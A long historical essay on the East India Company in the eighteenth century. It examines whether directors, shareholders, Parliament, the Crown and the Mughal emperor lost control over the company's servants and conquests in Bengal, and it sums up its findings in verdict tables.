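An old imperial grant let the company move its export goods through Bengal free of duty under a permit called a *dustuk*. After Plassey, the company's servants used the permits for goods that Bengal both produced and consumed, such as salt, betel nut, tobacco and grain. Neither the company nor its servants had any right to that trade.

Monckton Jones explains how the abuse drove out competitors. An Indian merchant paid a toll at each of many customs posts, while an Englishman with a permit paid nothing and could get his supplies for half the cost. As fewer merchants paid, the toll collectors often raised their rates to make up the sum they owed the government. The Indian merchant then had to charge more, so the Englishman could undersell him and still charge more than the old market price. Some English traders also forced villagers to buy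 from them above the going rate.

Mir Qasim lost revenue and protested. When he could not make the English pay duties, he abolished them for everybody, which wiped out the English advantage. Most of the Calcutta councillors were in the trade and insisted on their privilege, and war broke out in 1763. The directors had unintentionally made war more likely in 1761, when they dismissed several councillors for signing an insolent letter. The governor, Henry Vansittart, wanted a compromise with Mir Qasim, but the vacancies helped give the governor's opponents a majority.

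The treaty that restored Mir Jafar gave the councillors what they had been fighting for. It exempted the English from every duty except 2½ per cent on salt, and made Indian merchants pay the old duties again. By then the council could not manage its own agents either. In May 1764 its members blamed the agents' "licentiousness" on the fact that the company's courts had no power over crimes committed up country and the English refused to let the nawab's officers have any.

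#### The directors' letters

On 8 February 1764, before they had seen the treaty, the directors ordered "a final and effectual end" to the inland trade. In May the General Court, where returned servants held stock, recommended that the directors reconsider. In their next letter, of 1 June, they kept the ban in force until there was a fairer scheme. They told the council to consult the nawab, draw up a plan with his "free will and consent", and send it to London for directions. The directors thought the treaty so unjust to the nawab and his people that it could not bring lasting peace. They also objected on financial grounds, finding it extraordinary that such a profitable trade had brought the company nothing.

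Clive sailed for India as the directors sent this letter. In 1765 his Select Committee, a small body to which they had given extraordinary powers, set up the Society of Trade, a monopoly of salt, betel nut and tobacco. The company was to receive a 35 per cent duty on the salt, about £120,000 a year. All civil servants above the rank of writer and the senior army officers held shares according to rank. The committee neither obtained the nawab's consent nor waited for a reply from London. Clive argued that the company had taken over the nawab's revenues and taken his place, and that the servants would have had no income while they waited for an answer.

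The directors rejected the plan. The Select Committee then resolved to close the Society on the following 1 September, when the salt contracts ran out, and Clive cited this resolution to refute a charge that the partners had bound themselves to continue whatever the directors decided. In November 1767 the directors gave the servants a commission of 2½ per cent on the revenues in place of the trade. By Clive's account, the servants took the commission and traded as much as before, and the company received no duty at all. Clive had an interest in making the alternative to his scheme look bad, and he had once sold his own shares for £32,000, although he says he paid back about £20,000. But he concedes the most damaging point against him, that the directors had "positively and repeatedly ordered" their servants to keep out of the trade.

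The directors' later conduct suggests that they meant these prohibitions seriously, although they had long tolerated private business. They offered the servants a costly substitute for the trade, and the company later prepared a legal case against the Society. A volume in The National Archives contains the opinions of six lawyers, including the attorney-general and the solicitor-general, dated between June 1772 and February 1773.

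#### The diwani

The emperor's chief minister offered Clive the diwani in 1759. Monckton Jones thinks Clive would probably have accepted if the directors had not feared the jealousy of other European powers, and if he could have persuaded them to send more troops. She writes that by 1765 he had won them over to his plan of controlling Bengal in the emperor's name.

The directors' letter of 1 June 1764 is evidence that they did not intend to take the nawab's revenues. It told the council to pay particular regard to those revenues and to "the proper support of his government". If the directors had meant to take the revenues, they would hardly have written this to the men who were to do it. Fourteen months later, Clive accepted the diwani, the right to collect those revenues, from the emperor.

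The news reached London in the spring of 1766, and on 17 May the directors approved. They believed the nawab's government had collapsed and every Englishman in the country was acting as he pleased, so the company had to take charge. They wanted Indian officials to keep collecting the money under English supervision, because they considered Englishmen unfit for the work. On the same day they wrote to Clive condemning the fortunes their servants had made from the inland trade.

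Someone in Calcutta who read both letters could see that London thanked men who enriched the company and punished, or at least denounced, those who enriched themselves. The directors feared expensive wars but never gave back what a war had won, so a servant who succeeded in expanding British power had little to fear from them. In 1769 they decided to send out supervisors with authority over the councils. *The British Enlightenment and Ideas of Empire in India 1756-1773* (Ahmad, 2005) attributes this decision partly to their servants' insubordination. The ship carrying the supervisors disappeared after leaving the Cape.

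### Where the push for conquest came from

In *East Indian Fortunes* (1976) and other works, P. J. Marshall traces British expansion in Bengal mainly to the British who lived there. Their trade and ambitions drew the company into Indian politics, and London followed. Erikson and Bearman describe a similar account as the standard explanation of how British rule began. Philip Stern, in *The Company-State* (2011), objects to treating the company as a trading firm that became a government by accident. The company already had forts, courts, taxes and subjects in the seventeenth century, and its leaders thought of it as a political body. James Vaughn, in *The Politics of Empire at the Accession of George III* (2019), looks for the causes in Britain and argues that political conflict there created support for a territorial empire.

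For 1757 to 1765, the letters support Marshall on who took the initiative. Each change of nawab began in Madras or Calcutta, and news of it reached London months later. These dates support Clive's boast to the Commons that the servants had been "the Cabinet Council, who planned every thing", and that the directors surely could not claim the merit.

The directors ordered the war of 1686 and their servants wanted to end it, which fits Stern's explanation well but not Marshall's. But the government Stern describes was, in words that Mentz quotes, "urban, coastal, and maritime". A company could want to rule Bombay and Chittagong without wanting to rule a province that Clive thought had fifteen million inhabitants. Stern's argument helps to explain why the directors accepted the diwani so calmly, but it does not show that they had sent anyone to get it. In a dissertation on early Bombay, McCord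 also warns against assuming that the company had a single purpose, since directors and employees disagreed about what kind of power it should be.

Much of the evidence for British enthusiasm dates from after the revenue began to look enormous. Vaughn's case is stronger for 1764, when the company sent Clive back with unusual powers although everyone knew what he had done in 1757. Even then, the directors' instructions assumed that the nawab would keep his revenue and his government. Support in Britain better explains why nobody reversed the conquest than who began it. Marshall might not object to this view. Ahmad points out that Marshall's later work pays special attention to what British politicians believed about empire.

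### Verdicts on the directors

| Act | Where the directors stood | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| War against the Mughals, 1686-90 | They ordered it. | Kept control |
| Defence and surrender of Madras, 1744-46 | They set the spending, and the ransom needed their consent. | Kept control |
| Overthrow of Siraj-ud-Daula, 1757 | They gave no order, and kept the gains. | Bypassed |
| Replacement of Mir Jafar, 1760 | They gave no order, and kept the new districts. | Bypassed |
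| War with Mir Qasim, 1763-64 | They disliked costly wars, but banned the inland trade only after the fighting had begun. | Unclear |
| Presents from the new nawab, 1765 | They had forbidden them, and the order had arrived. | Lost control |
| The diwani, 1765 | They had expected the nawab to keep his revenue, and approved when he lost it. | Bypassed |
| Inland trade after the ban of 1764 | They banned it, rejected the Society of Trade and paid for a substitute, and the trade went on. | Lost control |

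In both cases, the directors lost control of how their servants enriched themselves. Neither case involved gaining territory or governing power, so neither belongs in a count of conquests.

How we judge the diwani depends on whether the directors could still have refused it in May 1766. They could have left the revenue with the nawab and kept the districts they already held. The shareholders had not yet raised their dividend because of the new income, and the state had not yet claimed its share. Refusing became much harder within a year, but by then the directors had already approved the diwani.

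The war with Mir Qasim comes closest to being a conquest outside the directors' control. Their servants started it to protect a trade that the company had no right to. The directors could not undo it, because Mir Qasim had ordered the killing of his English prisoners and fled before they could have intervened. But we lack proof that the councillors knew they were defying the directors. The verdict would change to *lost control* if an earlier order to respect Mir Qasim's customs duties were found to have reached Calcutta before the summer of 1763.

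## Did the shareholders lose control of the directors?

The directors who failed to stop the inland trade in Bengal answered to the proprietors, the company's voting shareholders, who elected them every April and could overturn their decisions. Both groups were based in London, so slow letters cannot explain any failure by the proprietors to control the directors. From 1758 the proprietors repeatedly overruled the directors, and twice they wanted more from India than the directors did. In 1764 they insisted on sending Clive back to Bengal, and in 1766-67 they voted themselves higher dividends on the basis of Bengal's revenue.

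### How the General Court voted

For almost fifty years after 1709 the General Court, the proprietors' meeting, gave the directors little trouble. Parker (1977), in *The Directors of the East India Company, 1754-1790*, found that many proprietors wanted only a safe investment, while the directors could rely on the votes of shipowners and suppliers who did business with the company. After Plassey there was more to fight over. Bowen (1991), in *The ‘Little Parliament’*, calls the General Court the company's "ultimate sovereign body". Any nine proprietors could demand a meeting, and according to figures Ahmad takes from Bowen's work, the Court met about five times a year in the 1740s, thirteen in the 1760s and 22 between 1770 and 1773.

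The first big fight, in 1758, was about who should govern Bengal. Most of the directors wanted several councillors to take turns as governor. Laurence Sulivan, a director who had served the company in Bombay, wanted one man in charge. His party persuaded the General Court to reverse the directors' decision. The party then ran its own list of candidates against the directors' list, and Sulivan became chairman.

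Until 1773 every shareholder with at least £500 of stock had one vote, however much more they owned. A man with £10,000 could therefore gain nineteen votes by lending his stock to friends in £500 lots and taking it back after the election. Contemporaries called this splitting. Ahmad traces it to Sulivan's supporters in 1758, but Parker finds no widespread use of it before 1763. That year Clive put £100,000 into it, enough for 200 votes. The British Library's list of his papers includes an account of his stock in other people's names and a certificate for exactly £500 of stock bought by the Reverend William Maskelyne, a member of his wife's family.

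In 1767 Parliament tried to stop splitting by barring anyone from voting on stock he had bought in the previous six months. The parties then split stock earlier, which exposed them to price changes for longer. Before the election of 1769, Sulivan's party borrowed a great deal of stock and promised to repay the lenders at a fixed price. Sulivan won his seat, but the market fell before his party could return the stock, and its members lost heavily.

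The Act of 1773 gave one vote for £1,000 of stock, two for £3,000, three for £6,000 and four for £10,000, and required a buyer to hold his stock for a year before voting. Previously, a man with £10,000 had one vote if he kept his stock together and twenty if he split it. He now had four or ten, so splitting multiplied his votes by two and a half instead of twenty. The Act also gave directors four-year terms, with only six seats to fill each year, so that they would depend less on the factions that elected them. In Parker's view, the Act mainly removed proprietors with an occasional interest in the company. The entrenched factions kept their power, and ministers found six seats easier to manage than twenty-four.

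### Clive and the election of 1764

Clive had a private reason to care who ran the company. It paid its former governor an income from land in Bengal, known as his jagir. This was rent the company had owed the nawab, Mir Jafar, for districts near Calcutta until he made it over to Clive in 1759. At the election of 1763 Clive spent his £100,000 supporting Sulivan's opponents and lost. The new directors immediately stopped his rent. Sulivan explained privately to the governor of Bengal that "all cordiality" between Clive and the directors was at an end.

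Early in 1764 London heard that Mir Qasim had gone to war with the company and killed his English prisoners. The British Library's *Minutes of General Courts of the Company* record meetings between 27 February and 2 May, many of them about the state of India. A crowded General Court asked Clive to return to India. He replied that he would not serve while Sulivan led the directors. Sulivan objected that the appointment would displace men already in post, and the directors asked for a ballot. The by-laws required nine proprietors to request one, and according to an account from Clive's side, nobody could find nine willing to do so among the more than 300 present.

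The directors appointed Clive in March and pressed him to sail before the April election. When he refused, they treated this as a resignation and asked the General Court for a new nomination, but the court angrily rejected the request. At the election on 25 April, Clive's ally Thomas Rous led a rival list and replaced Sulivan as chairman. Two days later Clive wrote to the directors with terms for his jagir, and a printed sheet, *Proposals received by the Honourable East India Company*, set out the question for a ballot. The company agreed to pay him the jagir's rent for another ten years, if he lived and the company kept the land.

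In this episode the proprietors controlled the directors, who had to appoint Clive against their wishes. But Clive was himself one of the most powerful proprietors. He made removing the chairman a condition of taking the job, and he had the money and friends to help bring it about.

The proprietors voted for Clive because they feared losing what the company already had in Bengal, not because they wanted conquest. But they knew that he had overthrown one nawab, and they chose him over Sulivan, a chairman who distrusted territorial ambition. In 1761 Sulivan had told Pitt that he would rather see the India trade end if it could not pay for itself without territory.

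### The dividends of 1766 and 1767

In 1765, before he reached Bengal, Clive secretly wrote to tell his agents in London to put all his money, and all they could borrow in his name, into company stock. When news of the diwani arrived the next spring, other speculators bought too. They stood to profit if the dividend rose, and the General Court could raise it. Ahmad describes how they worked together to force an increase on the directors. In September 1766 the proprietors voted for a dividend of 10 per cent over the directors' objections.

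On 6 May 1767 the shareholders went further and voted for a dividend of 12½ per cent. The title of the East India Company's *A protest against rescinding the East India dividend*, printed that year, records that three later General Courts confirmed the decision. It therefore did not depend on one surprise vote at a poorly attended meeting, although the same speculators could have come to all four.

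Dividends were a large expense for the company. On its capital of about £3.2 million, a dividend of 6 per cent cost £192,000 a year and one of 12½ per cent cost £400,000. When Parliament capped the dividend, it also changed how proprietors could vote on it. *A Caution to the Directors of the East-India Company*, a pamphlet on the new rules, quotes the clause that allowed future dividends only by ballot, at a General Court summoned for that purpose. It argues that the directors could not lawfully pay even the half-yearly 5 per cent they had already declared for July.

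So the proprietors controlled the directors. They received the dividend they voted for until Parliament, which had granted the company its privileges, reduced it. Parliament was not the proprietors' agent, so its intervention does not show that they had lost control of the directors.

The votes also made it harder to withdraw from Bengal, because anyone who had bought stock at the new price needed the revenue to continue. In this sense the shareholders pushed expansion on within a few months of the acquisition, though they had not ordered it.

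The directors sometimes deceived the shareholders. Bowen writes that in 1771-72 a group of directors ran a scheme to profit from the company's stock. It came to light only because a few well-informed shareholders, notably George Johnstone and William Crichton, kept asking questions in the General Court. The scandal ruined the chairman, Sir George Colebrooke. Shareholders could therefore punish directors once they knew what had happened, but the directors kept the accounts, and most shareholders had neither the time nor the knowledge to check them.

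### Servants who became their masters' masters

According to Parker, the servants wanted votes to protect property they had left in India, to help friends who were still there, and to win promotion. A servant who came home rich could buy stock and vote for the directors who would judge his old colleagues. He could also buy a seat in the House of Commons. Clive was a member while the House investigated his fortune, and Sulivan had been one since 1762.

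John Johnstone's case shows how useful such connections were. The company had dismissed him from its service in Bengal, but his brother George organised support among the family's Scottish friends. According to Parker, the General Court readmitted him in 1765 despite evidence of misconduct. In 1767 it also voted to drop the directors' lawsuits against him and others for taking presents from the new nawab.

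A servant could also influence the choice of directors without coming home. Richard Barwell, a servant in Calcutta who wanted to govern Bengal, had his sister Mary look after his interests in London. In 1773 she helped a family friend, the writer John Hawkesworth, become a director. Barwell was not sure how useful Hawkesworth would be, but promised to fund her efforts: "I will enable my attorneys to furnish you with the means."

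Adam Smith explained the attraction of such votes in a passage he added to *The Wealth of Nations* in 1784. He wrote that a man would buy £1,000 of stock for a share in "the appointment of the plunderers of India". If he could provide for his friends within a few years, he often cared little about the dividend or even the value of his stock. The figures support Smith, since a fall in the dividend from 12½ to 6 per cent cost the owner of £1,000 of stock £65 a year, and a single appointment in Bengal could be worth many times that to his family. Directors had similar motives, as their salary of £150 a year was far too little to explain what they spent on elections.

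Edmund Burke had gone further in December 1783, in a speech for a bill to take the government of India away from the directors. He said that in the General Court "the stock is bought to acquire the vote", and that the vote protected men who had made their fortunes in India or were still making them. He concluded that the Company's servants now chose the directors, instead of the directors choosing them. Burke wanted the bill to pass, but he knew the General Court first-hand because he had become a stockholder in 1780 and often spoke there.

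Burke probably exaggerated, because the returned servants shared the General Court with many other investors. Bowen counts 2,826 stock accounts in March 1773. Parker finds that returned servants rarely became directors. Five of the twenty-four directors in 1761 had been company servants in India. Seven of the directors in 1766 had, and four of those seven had first joined the board in the 1750s. Many returned servants preferred to stay out of sight and work through the General Court.

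Splitting their stock gave the richest returned servants a great deal of weight in the proprietors' meetings. Clive guessed that at least 800 proprietors attended a crowded meeting in March 1763, and his £100,000 could have supplied a quarter of them. But his side lost the election that followed. Lucy Sutherland's *The East India Company in Eighteenth-Century Politics* (1952), the standard account of these contests, stresses that Clive and Sulivan both won over other proprietors by promising quick financial gains. The returned servants needed allies, and they often fought each other. Those from Bengal resented Sulivan for promoting his Bombay friends over them.

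Burke's description fits best when a threat to one servant united the factions. Warren Hastings (not the Lord Hastings of the Singapore affair), who became governor-general in Bengal in the 1770s, had friends in almost every faction. The directors voted to recall him in 1776 and 1782, and both times the General Court stopped them.

The proprietors' victories over the directors made it harder for London to control India, and partly explain why the directors had such a weak hold on Bengal. In 1754 twelve of the twenty-four directors had served for ten years or more, but by 1759 only one had. A director who might lose his seat the next April had little time to learn the business and good reason not to offend a servant with friends among the voters. Servants could also hope that a change of directors would save them from punishment.

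### The Dutch investors, who had no vote

Investors in the Dutch East India Company had much less power. Its charter of 1602 gave them no general meeting and no part in choosing the directors. It did promise that after ten years the directors would present accounts and let investors withdraw their money.

Isaac Le Maire, one of the largest investors, had left the board in 1605 after a quarrel over his accounts. In January 1609 he sent a protest to Johan van Oldenbarnevelt, the leading statesman of Holland, about how the directors were using their monopoly and the investors' money. Le Maire was not a neutral witness, because he was discussing a rival company with the king of France, and he and his partners were selling shares they did not own, hoping to buy them more cheaply later. The directors complained, and in 1610 the States-General banned such sales.

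His complaint still had substance. *An Admiralty for Asia* (2010), a study of the protest by Oscar Gelderblom, Abe de Jong and Joost Jonker, argues that the charter put the States-General's interests ahead of the shareholders'. The state wanted a weapon against Spain and Portugal, so the directors spent part of the capital on war. The investors could not stop them by withdrawing their money. When the ten years ended in 1612, the States-General excused the directors from the promised settlement, and the capital became permanent.

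The investors protested again in 1622-23, when the charter was due for renewal. In pamphlets they demanded to see the accounts and accused the directors of enriching themselves through private deals with the company. The new charter gave the largest investors a part in nominating directors and a small committee to consult with the directors. But the committee's members had to keep what they learned secret, and small investors still had no vote.

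### Whether the right to sell is a form of control

A shareholder who dislikes what a company is doing can sell his shares. If enough shareholders sell, the price falls, and directors who own shares lose money too. On this view, no shareholder in either company lost control, since anyone who kept his shares had chosen to.

But selling a share changes its owner without taking any money out of the company. Jennings, in *The East India Company’s Transition*, dates the English company's permanent capital to 1657, and Mentz notes that permanent capital deprived shareholders of influence over their money. A Dutch investor who sold in 1612 could recover some of his savings, but he could not stop the directors from using his original payment to equip warships. He also had to accept a price that already reflected the directors' earlier decisions.

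In the English company, selling shares could strengthen the people the seller objected to. If Smith and Burke were right, some buyers wanted votes more than dividends and would pay for them even when the company was doing badly. Each cautious investor who sold to such a buyer made the General Court more favourable to the company's servants. The buyer's demand also helped keep up the share price, which weakened the discipline that a falling price was supposed to impose on the directors. An investor who sold quickly could protect his wealth, but selling gave him no control over what the company did in India.

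### Verdicts on the shareholders

| Act | Where the shareholders stood | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| War against the Mughals, 1686-90 | Directors with large holdings could outvote the other owners, whose wishes are hard to establish. | Unclear |
| Changes of nawab, 1757 and 1760 | They gave no order, and kept the gains. | Bypassed |
| War with Mir Qasim, 1763-64 | They gave no order, and heard of it too late to stop it. | Unclear |
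| Clive's return to Bengal, 1764 | They insisted on it against the chairman's wishes. | Kept control |
| The diwani, 1765 | They had not asked for it, and raised their dividend when they heard. | Bypassed |
| Dividends of 1766-67 | They overruled the directors. | Kept control |
| Dutch investors' right to withdraw, 1612 | The directors kept their money, with the state's permission. | Lost control |

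The Dutch investors get no verdict on the company's wars, because the charter never gave them a right to direct them.

The diwani is the hardest case. The proprietors chose Clive knowing what he had done in 1757, and they helped him remove the chairman most likely to restrain him. If they had also known that he meant to take the revenue of Bengal, they would have been leaving that decision to him, and the verdict would be *kept control*. Clive had told Pitt, a minister, in a private letter in 1759 that the company could take over Bengal, but no comparable evidence shows that he put such a plan to the General Court in 1764.

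## Did the Crown, Parliament and the Mughal emperor lose control of the company?

The proprietors and directors held their powers under a royal charter, which Parliament had confirmed and amended since 1698. In Bengal the company also depended on the Mughal emperor, who had let it trade there free of customs duty and later made it his revenue collector. All three authorities could therefore claim its obedience. The British state complained about the company's conquests but took a share of the proceeds. The emperor received a fixed payment, which stopped after a few years.

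### The Crown's permission to make war

The company existed only by royal grant, so the Crown's authority over it was beyond dispute. But the Crown had given away most of the relevant decisions. The charter of 1661, as Ilbert quotes it, let the company make war on non-Christians "in any place of their trade", as best served the company's advantage. This covered Bengal, where the company traded and the nawabs were Muslims. The charter of 1683 let the company raise whatever forces it thought "requisite and necessary". A war that the company's servants fought for their own private trade, like the one against Mir Qasim, hardly served the company's advantage, but the 1661 charter left that judgement to the company.

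The old company gave up its charters in 1709, and the merged company held its powers under a charter of 1698, which let it raise and train troops. In January 1758, before news of Plassey reached London, George II issued letters patent acknowledging the company's right to make war, which removed any doubt about whether that right had survived. He also let the company hand back or otherwise dispose of any territory it had taken, or might later take, from Indian rulers. It needed his permission only to dispose of places it had taken from Europeans.

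On these terms, it was hard to call a conquest in India disobedience. The ministers of 1661 were probably thinking of skirmishes around trading posts, and can hardly have meant to let a committee of merchants govern millions of people. It is harder to say this of the Crown in 1758. By then the company had fought a war in Bengal, royal warships had helped it retake Calcutta, and the Crown foresaw further conquests and left them to the company. Parliament was in much the same position, having extended the company's privileges in 1730 and 1744 without changing its military powers.

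The diwani was different because a minister had advised against a similar plan. In a letter of January 1759 to William Pitt, then the leading minister, Clive suggested that the emperor might grant sovereign authority over Bengal. Keith (1922) prints the letter in *Speeches and Documents on Indian Policy* and says that Pitt discouraged the idea. Clive's agent in London reported that Pitt thought neither the company nor the Crown should have such a revenue, because in the Crown's hands it would endanger liberty at home. Pitt gave no order and was out of office when Clive accepted the diwani in 1765, but Clive knew that Pitt had been against the plan.

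### The state's share, 1767

In July 1766, a few months after London heard about the diwani, Pitt returned to power as Earl of Chatham and tried to claim the revenue of Bengal for the Crown. Ahmad describes the legal dispute that followed. Chatham relied on an opinion by the government's law officers that land the company conquered belonged to the Crown, but land that Indian rulers granted to the company was its own property. He argued that the company had won the revenue by conquest, while the company's supporters pointed to the emperor's grant. Both sides had a case, since the emperor made the grant after the company had defeated him and his allies.

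The government had also weakened its own claim. During peace talks in 1762, ministers had told the French that the company's disputed territory was its "exclusive property", and that the Crown had no right to interfere. Opponents now called Chatham's claim an attack on private property, and members of his own ministry had doubts about it. The government settled for £400,000 a year. It needed the money because the Commons had just cut the land tax at a cost of about £500,000 a year.

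The Act of 1767, which Keith prints, described the state's agreement with the company as temporary. The company would keep its new territory for two years from February 1767 and pay the state £200,000 every half-year. Parliament later extended the term. If the company failed to pay, the state could sue for the debt, with damages at 15 per cent a year. If a foreign power seized part of the territory, the payment would fall in proportion to the lost income, so the Treasury, like the shareholders, had a financial interest in keeping Bengal.

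Chatham's retreat was a failure to gain ownership of the revenue rather than a loss of control. He had not tried to return the revenue to the nawab or to stop the company from collecting it. By setting a term of two years, Parliament also treated the territory's future as its own decision. The state left the company in possession and took an annual share, so the company had *bypassed* the state. Keith is harsher, and accuses Parliament of tacitly conniving at the misgovernment of Bengal by making the payment a condition of the company's staying there.

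The arrangement did little to improve the government of Bengal. Ahmad cites a later complaint in the *Annual Register*, a yearly chronicle of public affairs, that ministers in 1767 had given the company no new powers or rules to suit its changed condition. Bowen (2009), in *Crown and Company (I)*, writes that ministers and the company pursued different priorities in India, and that the resulting confusion lasted until 1772. Parliament could have regulated the company during those years, but it mostly limited the dividend and collected the money.

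### The loan and the Regulating Act, 1772 to 1773

Bowen (2009), in *Attempts at reform (II)*, describes how the company sank deeper into financial crisis because Bengal's revenue had not brought the expected gains. After the Bengal famine of 1770, the directors had to ask the government to excuse them from their annual payment.

For decades the state had borrowed from the company in return for renewing its privileges, and the loans that Ilbert lists come to more than £4 million. In 1773 the state instead lent the company £1.4 million at 4 per cent. It also suspended its claim to the £400,000 a year and limited the dividend to 6 per cent until the company had repaid the loan. The directors could no longer refuse regulation as an attack on their property, because without the loan the company faced bankruptcy.

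In May 1773 the Commons agreed to two resolutions proposed by General John Burgoyne, who had chaired an inquiry into the company. The first declared that all territory acquired by military force, or by treaty with foreign princes, belonged by right to the state. This removed the distinction between conquest and grant on which the company had relied in 1767. The other declared it illegal for people entrusted with the state's powers to keep such acquisitions for themselves. But although the House recorded what Clive had received from Mir Jafar, it declined to say that he had abused his powers, and voted that he had rendered great services to his country.

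The resolutions were not law, and the Regulating Act, which Parliament passed the next month, left the question of ownership open. It provided for the government of Bengal "during such time as" the territory remained in the company's possession. The Act named the first governor-general and his council. It also required the directors to give ministers copies of any passages on revenue, government and war in letters from India, within fourteen days of receiving the letters. This gave ministers a right to know what was happening, which they had lacked in 1765.

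Warren Hastings, who was to be the first governor-general, blamed the company's constitution. In November 1773 he wrote to the directors that it was "nowhere to be traced but in ancient charters" meant for trading posts. A governor usually served three years, long enough to make a fortune but not a reputation. He had only one vote on his council, and London was too far away to settle its disputes. Hastings wanted the governor to be able to overrule his colleagues in urgent cases, provided he recorded his decision and took full responsibility for it.

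Parliament's Regulating Act of 1773 bound the governor-general to follow the majority of his council and gave him a casting vote only in a tie. A hostile majority obstructed Hastings until one of its members died in 1776. The Act also led to a new Supreme Court in Calcutta, meant to protect Indians from oppression by Europeans. *Hastings's Administration*, a chapter from a history of India, blames Parliament for creating two independent powers without defining the limits of their authority. Banglapedia's *Pitt's India Act, 1784* concludes that corruption remained as rampant as before.

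The Act required Madras and Bombay to get Calcutta's consent before fighting or making treaties with Indian rulers. In March 1775, five months after the new government took office in Calcutta, the Bombay council made a treaty promising troops to a claimant to the leadership of the Marathas, the strongest power in western India. In return he was to cede the port of Bassein and Salsette, a large island next to Bombay that the council had already occupied. Calcutta condemned the treaty as unauthorised and sent an envoy to make peace, but the directors approved of Bombay's actions. The fighting later resumed, and when it ended in 1782 the company kept Salsette.

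Parliament had gained a share of control, but less than the Act suggested. It chose the rulers of Bengal, and ministers could read their letters. Yet within months a subordinate council broke Parliament's rule on war, and the directors supported the council. Parliament too was *bypassed* over Salsette, which it could have made the company give back but did not.

### Fox's bill and the Act of 1784

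In May 1782 the House of Commons resolved that the directors ought to recall Hastings. The directors agreed, but the proprietors overruled them and he stayed. The company knew what the Commons wanted, but a resolution of one House was not legally binding, and only an Act of Parliament could have ordered the recall. The proprietors therefore disobeyed no legal order, though this looks like the clearest defiance of Parliament in the company's history.

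Charles James Fox, who led a coalition ministry with Lord North, tried to pass such an Act in 1783. His bill would have transferred the directors' powers to seven commissioners named by Parliament for four years. Because the commissioners would also have controlled appointments in India, opponents accused Fox of seizing the company's patronage for his party. The bill passed the Commons by 208 votes to 102. George III then let the peers know that he would regard anyone who voted for it as his enemy. The Lords rejected it by 95 votes to 76, and the king dismissed the ministry.

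The company had campaigned hard against the bill, but it could not have defeated it alone. The king and the Lords, who also opposed the bill, stopped the Commons from taking control of the company. The bill failed because the state was divided, so its defeat does not show that the company had escaped state control.

Pitt's son, William Pitt the Younger, became prime minister and produced a milder scheme. His Act of 1784 created the Board of Control, which the proprietors could not overrule as they had overruled the directors in 1782. The Act left appointments to the directors because Pitt wanted ministers to direct policy without also acquiring thousands of jobs to give away. According to Philips, Pitt kept all twenty-four directors, against the advice of some of his followers, because he thought so large a body would be harder for politicians to influence and would spread the company's patronage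 widely.

The Act also declared, in words that the Commons had adopted in 1782, that schemes of conquest in India were "repugnant to the wish, the honour and policy of this nation". It barred the governor-general from starting an aggressive war without the consent of the directors or their Secret Committee, so one who did so would knowingly be breaking the law. But the clause still allowed defensive wars, which an ambitious governor could try to provoke or invent. Ministers could also authorise a war themselves, because the Secret Committee passed on the Board's secret orders.

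Historians have often written as if nobody could have prevented the company's later conquests. Keith writes that Parliament disavowed dominion but "facts proved too strong to be resisted". Muir (1915), in *The Making of British India*, claims that the traders never planned or wanted their empire, and that almost all their chief representatives in India went out determined to avoid conquest. The company's war of 1686 is one exception to this account. The account also leaves out Parliament's reviews of the company's privileges every twenty years, when it chose to renew them over a larger territory. The declaration of 1784 is good evidence that Parliament opposed conquest, but it does not show that Parliament was unable to prevent it.

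### The takeover, 1793 to 1858

The terms of those renewals show how firmly Parliament controlled the company itself. The *East India Company Act 1793* extended the monopoly for twenty years from March 1794, after which Parliament could end it on three years' notice. In 1813 Parliament opened the India trade to other merchants and asserted the Crown's sovereignty over the company's territory, which settled the question that Chatham and Burgoyne had raised. Lord Grenville, a former prime minister, proposed that the Crown govern India directly. Parliament rejected his proposal and chose to leave the company in charge because, according to Keith, it did not want to reopen the dispute over patronage.

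The Act of 1833 ended the company's trade and made it, in Keith's words, "merely an agency for the government of India". In 1853 Parliament renewed the company's rule without setting an end date, and opened its civil service to competitive examination, which took away the directors' most valuable patronage. After the rebellion of 1857 the company petitioned to keep governing India. Ministers dismissed the petition, and the Act of 1858 transferred the whole government to the Crown.

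Choi offers one explanation for this steady growth of state power in an undergraduate honours thesis, *Corruption and Malfeasance as a Catalyst for East India Company State-building, 1784-1858* (2016). Choi argues that misconduct by the company's servants gave the British government a justification for extending its control. Events from 1772 to 1784 fit this argument, since each scandal or financial failure led to a new law. The argument fits 1813 less well, because the merchants who wanted the India trade opened had their own reasons for attacking the monopoly.

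Parliament regained control of the company in stages, and the company could not stop it. Ministers also controlled the governors-general in some of the later wars, but not in others.

### The emperor's grants

In 1717 the emperor Farrukhsiyar exempted the company from customs duties throughout his territories in return for annual payments of 3,000 rupees in Bengal and 10,000 at Surat. This grant was the basis of the passes that the company's servants misused for private trade after Plassey. Even in 1717 the emperor's authority in Bengal was weak. Ahmad notes that the grant was worth little without the cooperation of local rulers, and that between 1727 and 1749 the nawabs made the company pay extra to trade undisturbed.

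In April 1765 the directors wrote to Clive that the emperor could not have meant the passes to ruin his own merchants and revenue. They said nobody had read the grant that way "until our own servants first invented it, and afterwards supported it by violence". The company, which held the grant, thus admitted that its own men had abused it. The emperor could not make them stop, and he had *lost control* of how they used it.

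The diwani gave the company a much closer relation to the Mughal emperor. Emperors had traditionally split the government of each province between two officers. The subahdar commanded the troops, kept order and ran the criminal courts, while the diwan collected the revenue and administered civil justice. In 1717 one man took both offices in Bengal and became its first nawab, which made the province almost independent. The emperor Shah Alam formally revived the old division when he appointed the company as diwan on 12 August 1765, but by then the company already controlled the nawab as well.

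Keith prints the terms of the grant and the agreements that went with it:

- The emperor was to receive 2.6 million rupees a year, roughly £300,000, in monthly instalments from 1 September 1765. The nawab owed the money and the company guaranteed it.
- The nawab was to receive 5,386,131 rupees a year for his household, his troops and the dignity of his office.
- The company could keep whatever revenue remained, because it had to maintain a large army to protect the provinces.
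- The emperor was to keep the districts of Kora and Allahabad, which the ruler of Oudh ceded to him under a separate treaty.
- The company was to hold the office "from generation to generation, for ever and ever", and no Mughal official could dismiss or remove it.

The last of these terms left the emperor with almost no means of controlling his new officer. He could not dismiss the company or inspect its accounts, and he could not withhold its pay because it took its share directly from the revenue. He had to rely on the company's goodwill and its promise to pay him.

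The company kept the promise for about six years. In 1771 Shah Alam left Allahabad to recover his capital, Delhi, with the help of the Marathas, whom the company regarded as dangerous rivals. The directors had suggested in 1768 that such a move would give them a good opportunity to withhold his money. Hastings withheld it from 1772 and in 1773 refused to resume payment. That year he also sold Kora and Allahabad to the ruler of Oudh for 5 million rupees.

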